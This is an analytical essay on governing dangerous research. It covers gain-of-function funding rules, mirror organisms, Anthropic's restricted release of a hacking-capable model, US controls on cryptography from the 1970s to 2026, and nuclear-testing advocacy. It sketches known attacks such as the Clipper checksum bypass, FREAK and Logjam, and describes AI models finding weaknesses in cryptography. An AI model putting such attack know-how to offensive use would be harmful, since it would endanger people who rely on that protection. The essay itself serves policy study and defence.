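| July 2026 | Federal funding ban | Seven dangerous outcomes, in any pathogen | NIH guidance was still pending in mid-November |

Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause in funding, after two years of argument about bird flu had failed to bring one about. That year government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but they happened in laboratories that should have had the best safety procedures in the country. One group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of potential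 pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely. After pausing the funding, the government commissioned a risk-benefit analysis and consulted the board again before it settled on new rules.

"Gain-of-function" was a poor name for what the government wanted to control, because it can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, shouted at each other in a hearing about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required special review under the 2017 rules. Epstein thinks each was right by his own definition.

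Epstein considers one condition in the early rules the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. The 2013 version allowed researchers to create a more contagious bird flu virus only if the virus could also arise naturally. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and an escape or theft would be the only likely way for it to start a pandemic. The 2017 rules kept a version of this condition, but the 2024 policy dropped it, which Epstein finds hard to explain.

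The health department reviewed only four proposals under the 2017 rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some of the 63 may work at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein is still concerned, because either the people who apply the rules don't understand them or most of the relevant research escapes review.

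President Trump issued an order in May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with poor oversight, and suspended support for such research elsewhere. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

Under its policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) refuses to fund research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review any project that researchers think might fall into this category. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say the rules don't apply to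 them. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. A Harvard Medical School list of policy changes, with entries up to 16 November, still described NIH's guidance as pending and the suspended research as paused.

### The limits and costs of funding rules

All the federal measures depended on the government's power to withhold its own money. Only Congress can restrict what Americans do with private money, and it has no authority over laboratories abroad. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. In 2022, for example, Boston University said that the federal rules did not cover one of its coronavirus studies because the study had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public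 Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The government can influence some work it doesn't fund by attaching conditions to its grants. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life science money must also report risky research that others fund. In November, NIH applied the same method to DNA screening. From July 2027, its grant recipients may buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but an attacker without a grant can still look for a supplier that doesn't.

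Epstein suggests using an existing law on dangerous germs and toxins, which applies regardless of who funds the work. The government could add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list the law covers. But a court might object that if a rule depends on an experiment's outcome, researchers can't know in advance whether they will break it.

Even a perfect funding rule would not stop a terrorist or a secret state programme, but it could reduce the number of dangerous strains and methods that honest scientists create and others might steal or copy. That benefit shrinks if scientists elsewhere do the same experiments. The 2026 policy also does not restrict purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Otherwise, a researcher who used AI to design a virus would face the funding ban only when they proposed to make it.

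Scientists have a serious case that the present limits harm public health. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests. ASM (2026) later objected that the 2026 policy had broad definitions and high penalties and would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is a poor fit for a measure against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

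Some supporters of tighter controls share part of this concern. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for them, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The government replies that it has not banned work on vaccines, treatments or other essential medical products.

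The critics' best examples are very different from the ferret experiments that started the dispute. The old rules caught four proposals in seven years, while the order led to the suspension of ten times as many projects within months. If the old count was roughly right, most of the suspended work was probably not the kind people feared, but if the survey was right, the old rules missed a lot of dangerous work. Without a reliable count of dangerous experiments, it is hard to know how much safety the government gains for the research it gives up.

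### The warning about mirror life

Biologists have agreed much more readily about mirror organisms, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms. They included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who had given up her work towards a mirror cell. According to Epstein, they feared that mirror organisms could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and cause lethal infections on a vast scale.

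Their evidence was necessarily indirect, and they set it out in a technical report of about 300 pages. The immune system recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that the body's enzymes struggle to break down mirror proteins, and breaking proteins down is an important step in making antibodies. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack mirror bacteria either.

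The scientists argued that mirror bacteria might survive even though much of the food around them would have the wrong form, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and ordinary bacteria can live on those. This makes survival plausible but doesn't show how well mirror bacteria would grow inside a patient. Nobody can test that directly without creating them, which the scientists want to prevent. They thought creating them would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

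Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risk from mirror organisms, and the US National Academies began reviewing it. The US government took the most concrete step by including the creation of mirror organisms in its 2026 funding ban. The 2024 policy would probably have missed them, because it covered changes to existing pathogens and a mirror organism might not count as an existing pathogen. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that no government has yet banned the research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

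The "No Blue Sky" principle helps explain why agreement came more easily on mirror life than on bird flu. Flu researchers could argue that a contagious H5N1 might arise naturally and that the world should prepare for it. A mirror bacterium is very unlikely to arise naturally, so making one would create a new danger without helping anyone prepare for an existing threat. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

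The warning also came before any company or laboratory had a working organism to give up, which made restraint easy. It is unclear whether the agreement would last if mirror cells became feasible and someone found a profitable use for them.

By publishing, the scientists risked drawing attention to a danger that few people had considered. A risk that comes from spreading true information is called an information hazard. The choice looks reasonable because no one was close to being able to make the organism, and funders could immediately start refusing to pay for the work. The board did not have that lead time in 2011, because the altered flu viruses already existed.

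### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a problem similar to the board's. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered much better at hacking than earlier models. Software makers could use the model to find and repair flaws in their products, but criminals could use it to break in. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public.

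This was selective disclosure, and it worked where the plan for the flu papers had failed, partly because Anthropic controlled the model. Participants could use the model without receiving a copy to pass on, and the company could withdraw access at any time, whereas a laboratory that received a list of flu mutations would have had it permanently. Anthropic could also choose the recipients, while the board needed a government agency to run the system and other countries to accept it. The disadvantage is that a private company decided whose software would get help first.

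A software maker can do more with knowledge of a security flaw than a health ministry can with knowledge of dangerous flu mutations. Once the software maker repairs the flaw and users install the update, knowing about it no longer helps an attacker much. The ministry can watch for the mutations, but it still has to develop vaccines and treatments.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders can use the ability to exploit flaws to decide which ones to fix first, but they have to find them before they can fix them. On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from attackers, but it is less certain how much the chosen defenders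 gained from their head start.

The head start was also short. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company no longer relied only on choosing its customers and began to filter what the public could ask. The filters may have kept the most dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, but only to the extent that they worked against a much larger and less trustworthy group of users.

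Competitors also limit how long a restricted release can help. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a developer keeping pace with the trend would have matched its ability to exploit flaws by about November, whatever Anthropic did. That developer might have weaker safeguards or might publish the model for anyone to download. So the value of a restricted release depends mostly on how much defenders can repair in those months. The maker of a popular web browser can find a flaw, fix it and update most users within weeks, but a hospital may keep a vulnerable scanner for years.

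## Government control of cryptography research, from the 1970s to December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Until the 1970s governments did most of the advanced work on it, largely in secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then spent more than twenty years trying to limit what universities and companies could publish or sell. Most of that effort failed in 2000. In late 2026 news organisations reported that the NSA was trying again, because AI companies had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet.

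Such weaknesses could cause damage on a national scale. For example, an attacker who could forge the signature on a software update might be able to install malicious software on millions of machines, including those that run power grids. But unlike a bomb or a dangerous virus, cryptography mainly protects people, so a badly chosen control can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so both sides have to share it secretly beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. They also proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute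 of Technology (MIT), found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than finding the factors of 3,233. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. The owner can also use the private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

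### A letter, two secrecy orders and a voluntary review

US export law treated cryptography as a munition and also covered technical information about it. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that sharing cryptography research with foreigners at its conferences might be illegal. The institute published much of the new research in the field. Meyer didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry accepted this.

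The letter still led MIT to delay mailing copies of the RSA paper for months while its lawyers studied the rules. Hellman also presented two students' work himself at a conference that October, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring a licence to publish such research was unconstitutional.

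That spring the government also used a 1951 law that lets it forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications. It issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler. Anyone who broke such an order could go to prison for two years. Both men protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

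The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion, although his agency rarely made public statements. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that open research could help foreign governments protect their own messages and read American ones. The details were secret, so his listeners could not check his claim.

In February 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, though Davida dissented. The agency could suggest changes or ask researchers not to publish, but they could refuse. Some researchers submitted papers and others refused on principle, but how many took part is poorly documented. The system did not stop the field from growing, and a major annual conference on cryptography began that summer.

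In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle after the National Security Agency objected. John Gilmore, a programmer, received a copy and posted it on the internet. The agency could persuade a cooperative employer to withhold a paper, but it could not persuade everyone who already had a copy to do the same.

American physicists had accepted a similar review of fission papers in 1940, when most of them feared a German bomb. In 1981, few cryptographers thought their papers endangered the country, and many thought banks and ordinary people needed better protection.

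### Export limits and PGP

The agency controlled products more successfully than papers. By the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export ordinary software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by the Netscape web browser. The search took eight days. The American version of the browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

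The limit was much harder to enforce against individuals. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let a textbook on cryptography leave the country but refused a licence for a disk of the program code printed in the book. Zimmermann's supporters therefore published PGP's code in books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program legally.

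Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. A foreign government or criminal group could buy one of these, while American companies lost sales.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key, which was strong for the time, but two government agencies would each hold half of a separate key built into the chip. With every call the chip would send a block of data containing the call's key in encrypted form. Police with a court order could collect the two halves, open the block and listen. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block passed a check.

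Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered in 1994 that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. His equipment could test roughly 26 blocks a second, so it took 42 minutes on average to find a fake that worked. A user could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the police access. The wait made the trick awkward for phone calls, but much less so for email or stored files.

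Blaze's evidence was precise, and anyone with the equipment could repeat the test. It made the plan harder to defend, but the plan would probably have failed anyway. Privacy groups had already collected tens of thousands of signatures against it, companies doubted that foreigners would buy phones the US government could tap, and the government itself was the main customer. The administration gave up on the chip by 1996.

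### The security case for the controls

The government had good reasons for concern. Allied codebreaking had helped win the Second World War, and wiretaps helped the police investigate terrorism and organised crime. Louis Freeh, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), told Congress about Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up American airliners and kept encrypted files about the plot on his laptop. Aum Shinrikyo encrypted records too, and Japanese investigators could read them only because they found the key on a floppy disk.

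Defenders of the controls could also point out that delay was valuable even if strong encryption eventually spread. As long as most products had weak encryption or none, the NSA could read more foreign messages. The size of that benefit is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it properly.

In 1996, a National Research Council panel reviewed the policy, and thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and heard the classified case. The panel accepted that wider use of strong encryption would make the work of police and spies harder, but concluded that it would do more good than harm. The cleared members also said that people didn't need the secret details to debate the policy, which undercut Inman's appeal to evidence he couldn't share.

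Later figures suggest that encryption hindered the police less in the short run than Freeh expected. American courts began collecting data on encryption in wiretaps in 2001, and reported no case in which investigators could not get past it until 2012, when they reported four. The number has risen since phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default. These figures leave out foreign intelligence, which was the NSA's main concern.

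### Why the controls ended

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that program code is speech protected by the Constitution. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules first. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about code in 2000, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

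In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post open-source code if they notified officials. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but so did the software industry's lobbying, growing internet trade and the foreign products. By then the limits were visibly costing American companies money and doing less and less to keep encryption from anyone else.

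### How export rules weakened websites in 2015

The controls did further damage fifteen years after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s, developers had added support for weak "export" keys to web servers so that they could serve foreign customers, and many servers still accepted these keys long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers found two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam.

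In a FREAK attack, an attacker between a browser and a website, for instance on a shared wireless network, changed the browser's request for a normal, strong connection into a request for export encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 in rented computing power and read or alter the traffic. Websites often used the same weak key for days, so an attacker could factor it once and use it many times. When researchers scanned secure websites, about a third still accepted export keys, including the NSA's public site.

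Logjam was an attack on Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key. Most of the work in breaking a 512-bit version depends only on one prime number, and 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of preparation for a given prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

The weak keys existed because the export rules had encouraged companies to build them, and by 2015 they endangered Americans as well as the foreigners the NSA had wanted to watch. Browser makers were also responsible because they had introduced the fault behind FREAK, and website owners could have disabled the weak keys years earlier. There is no public evidence that criminals used either method widely before researchers reported it.

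### The discoveries of 2026

AI systems were making progress at breaking cryptography by the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone at immediate risk.

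On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which cryptography was affected. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

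The government had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Both descriptions can be true if an attack still needs more work or computing power than most attackers have. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

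The rest depends on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, gives the most detailed account. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether all three had complied.

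Reuters reported the same day that they had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that Google's work had nearly stopped in November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to one source. The New York Times had already reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Three news organisations with their own sources make the request fairly credible, but its scope is uncertain. In late November, Anthropic published theoretical research on attacking another kind of cryptography, so either that research predated the halt or the halt did not cover everything.

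Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions. Researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency might see significant findings first. AI companies might have to limit customers' use of their models to look for flaws in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)). This general denial doesn't settle whether the agency asked for a halt to one type of research. The companies didn't mention a pause in their joint statement either.

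### Reported reviews of unreleased models

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name any or give the reasons. No other outlet has yet reported as much.

Earlier reports make it more plausible. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August officials told leading developers the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons.

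VandeHei thinks the secret reviews show foresight, and there is a case for them. The NSA has unusual expertise in codebreaking, and a public explanation of why it held back a model might tell attackers what to look for. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviews find real dangers, treat competing companies fairly or needlessly delay useful products. A government could reduce this problem by publishing how many models it reviewed and delayed, without describing the dangers it found.

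### Tools for protection and methods of attack

The controls of the 1970s to 1990s and the request reported in 2026 differ most in what they target:

| | 1977 to 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly tools that protect messages | New methods of breaking them |
| Who had to comply | Academics, programmers and software companies | Three AI companies, according to Reuters |
| Checking compliance | Easy for published papers and products, hard for copies sent abroad | Depends largely on what the companies disclose |
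| Alternatives abroad | 805 products by 1999 | Other laboratories may find the same weaknesses, but nobody knows when |
| Result | The government gave up most controls | Too early to judge |

Limiting protective tools leaves law-abiding people easier to attack, while determined criminals can get the tools elsewhere. Withholding a method of attack doesn't weaken anyone's existing protection. It is also easier to ask three companies to keep a secret than to ask every mathematician and programmer in the country.

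Cryptographers can't completely separate attack from defence, because they learn to trust a code by trying to break it. The history of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, shows how keeping an attack secret can weaken defence. Its designers at IBM had discovered a powerful new method of attack by 1974. They made the cipher resistant to it but kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli researchers published the method around 1990, and IBM then confirmed that it had already known about it. For about sixteen years, secrecy had kept the method from hostile codebreakers who hadn't found it themselves. But other designers didn't know what to defend against, and some of their ciphers turned out to be vulnerable.

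Other secrets in the field did not last as long. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and academics had rediscovered them by 1977. How long a finding stays secret depends on how many capable people are looking for it and how good their tools are. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others with similar AI models could too.

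### Goldwasser's argument and the value of delay

Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If honest researchers stop, an adversary may find a weakness first, and defenders won't know they need to act. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument with approval, although both had reportedly stopped some of their own work.

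The argument is stronger against stopping research than against keeping the results secret for a while. If the research had been stopped, the government would not have had the companies' findings, which gave it a reason to speed up the move to new standards. But defenders needed to know only which systems to replace, not how to break them.

A rule suggested by the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to show who would benefit from temporary secrecy. Let x be the number of years that data must stay private, y the years needed to replace the old cryptography, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed if

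x + y > z

Suppose an attacker will find the weakness in one year. A company that replaces its systems in six months can protect data that only needs to stay private for a few weeks. A government agency that takes four years will be exposed for about three years. If secrecy delays the attacker by another year, the company gains little and the agency's exposure falls to about two years. But a medical record that must stay private for ten years is at risk in every case if someone copies the encrypted version before the upgrade. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

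Secrecy is therefore most useful for organisations that are slow to upgrade but have short-lived secrets, and for digital signatures, which an attacker has to forge while people still rely on them. Many organisations are slow to upgrade. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A discovery that two companies have already made is very unlikely to stay secret for nine years, so a delay is much more useful if governments also bring those deadlines forward.

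The new standards must also be sound, and several rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's research in November had no practical consequences for current systems, but the company said the work did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The NSA has kept the standards unchanged. If attack research stopped now, organisations would spend years moving to methods that fewer people were testing.

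In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements. The attack on HAWK supports his argument, since researchers found the flaw before people depended on HAWK. A sensible restriction would therefore apply for a fixed time to the details of attacks on systems in use, and leave researchers free to attack their proposed replacements.

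Compulsory clearances would probably go too far. The US normally gives them only to citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign. When the administration briefly barred foreigners from using Mythos earlier in 2026, the ban shut out some of the people who had built it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Giving the NSA a first look at new findings would do less harm, but the agency also breaks codes and might be tempted to use a weakness before helping to fix it. Its behaviour in December was reassuring, since it urged operators to upgrade sooner than the companies had expected. A fixed deadline for telling maintainers of affected systems about a weakness would make the public less dependent on the agency's good intentions.

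## Nuclear winter, The Day After and the freeze campaign

Specialists did most of the arguing about cryptography. Opponents of nuclear weapons also tried to persuade the general public, using laboratory measurements, marches, ballots, a climate model and a television film between the 1950s and the 1980s. These methods addressed much the same danger, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of evidence-based and informal advocacy.

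### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

A miscalculated American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 contaminated nearby Pacific atolls, American servicemen and Japanese fishermen. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) describes public hostility to such tests, as well as scientists' appeals of the time about nuclear war in general, including a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. A group of scientists and other residents in St. Louis, Missouri, took up the narrower problem of radioactive material from tests getting into children's milk.

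Strontium-90, a product of fission, behaves chemically like calcium. Rain brings it down onto pastures, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. In December 1958 the group, called the Committee for Nuclear Information, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. It collected 320,000 teeth over twelve years, with help from schools, churches and dentists, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. A university laboratory measured the strontium in them. Because a tooth takes up most of its calcium while forming, the scientists could compare children born in different years to see how exposure had changed.

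The first results appeared in *Science* in November 1961 and showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in the teeth of children born during the 1950s. Later accounts usually say that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits the findings, including this one, with leading to the 1963 test ban. The 50-fold figure can't have contributed, because children born in 1963 didn't begin to lose their baby teeth until about 1969. President Kennedy could have known only about the earlier, smaller increase.

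Kennedy seems to have known about the survey. The committee sent its results to his science adviser, and the son of two founding members remembers Kennedy telephoning to speak to his mother in spring 1962. When Kennedy announced the treaty in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". History News Network thinks the uproar over children influenced him, but also says he was already seeking a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given him and Khrushchev another reason to want one. Protest was growing too, and in November 1961 women marched against testing in dozens of American cities. We can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the marches, because many marchers were mothers worried about strontium in milk.

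The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the average strontium level in baby teeth fell by half within four years. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground, so the treaty reduced the harm that scientists had measured but did not stop weapons development.

### Marches, ballots and votes in Congress

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged American peace groups to unite behind the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many of the groups had been asking only the United States to stop, and Forsberg told them most of the public would support a mutual halt.

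Most of the public supported the freeze. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it in March 1982, and that nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York on 12 June. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. About 18 million Americans voted, 60 per cent of them in favour, according to Nukewatch. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 per cent, with 20 per cent against.

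The campaign was much less successful at turning this support into policy. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder text that President Reagan supported. The White House had called or written to nearly every undecided member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but only after members had added many conditions. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) includes a clause that let the United States go on modernising its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate defeated a similar one.

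Forsberg's demand was easy to explain and to vote on, but politicians could also endorse the word "freeze" while removing most of the proposal's effect. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform, and he never negotiated one.

### How the nuclear winter study worked

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set fire to cities and forests and fill the air with smoke. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, then calculated how much the smoke would cool the ground. Three of them had studied a 1971 dust storm on Mars, in which dust high in the atmosphere absorbed sunlight and cooled the surface.

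Soot from a burning city would do the same. The sun heats the sooty air, which helps it to rise above the clouds, where rain can no longer wash the soot out. It spreads around the hemisphere and blocks the light. The amount of soot that gets that far depends on three quantities:

soot aloft = fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share that rain does not remove

In the scientists' main scenario, the superpowers exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. In another, they exploded only 100 megatons, all over cities, and the cold was almost as severe. The scientists used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air, so they couldn't simulate winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. They knew, however, that coasts would stay milder.

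Sagan, already famous as a television presenter, described the results to the public on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and scientists presented them at a conference in Washington the next day. The paper, *Nuclear winter*, followed in *Science* on 23 December. Its abstract gives land temperatures of −15 to −25°C for many of the simulated wars and calls the results "necessarily imprecise". In his *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) gave only the lowest figure, −25°C, for the main scenario and raised "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species", though he conceded that the effects might be milder than the team had calculated.

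In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) also argued for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that threshold at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the superpowers had about 50,000 nuclear weapons.

Powell, in a thesis on the campaign, accuses Sagan's team of bypassing normal scientific review in favour of publicity. This is partly unfair, because a longer version of the paper had circulated privately since March, and Sagan said that more than 100 scientists had examined it. The findings also had support from Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In August 1983 its scientists finished a study of a similar war and estimated that land in the Northern Hemisphere would cool by 5 to 10°C on average and by up to 30°C in places. Portside's *Investigating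 the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that they found themselves in "qualitative accord" with Sagan's team. But the Livermore study was internal, and for nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article most readers had no published paper to check.

### Were the first estimates too severe?

Critics objected to the simple model, its handling of rain and the choice of scenarios. Three-dimensional models soon included winds and oceans, and some predicted milder cooling. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, who worked on such models, concluded in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) that the average effect would be closer to an autumn than a winter.

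In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), the original team of Turco, Toon and colleagues replied that better data had changed their predictions only a little, although several inputs had changed a lot. Newer estimates of some kinds of fuel, such as timber in buildings, were a half to a third of the earliest ones. But the team now thought that each tonne of fuel would produce five or six times as much soot, and that rain would at first remove 10 to 25 per cent of it, down from 25 to 50 per cent. If the total amount of fuel was half the first estimate, the midpoints of these ranges would give about 3.6 times as much soot aloft as before (0.5 × 5.5 × (0.825 ÷ 0.625)). More realistic winds and oceans in the models reduced the predicted cooling. The predictions stayed similar partly because large corrections cancelled out, which is less reassuring than if the inputs had been right from the start.

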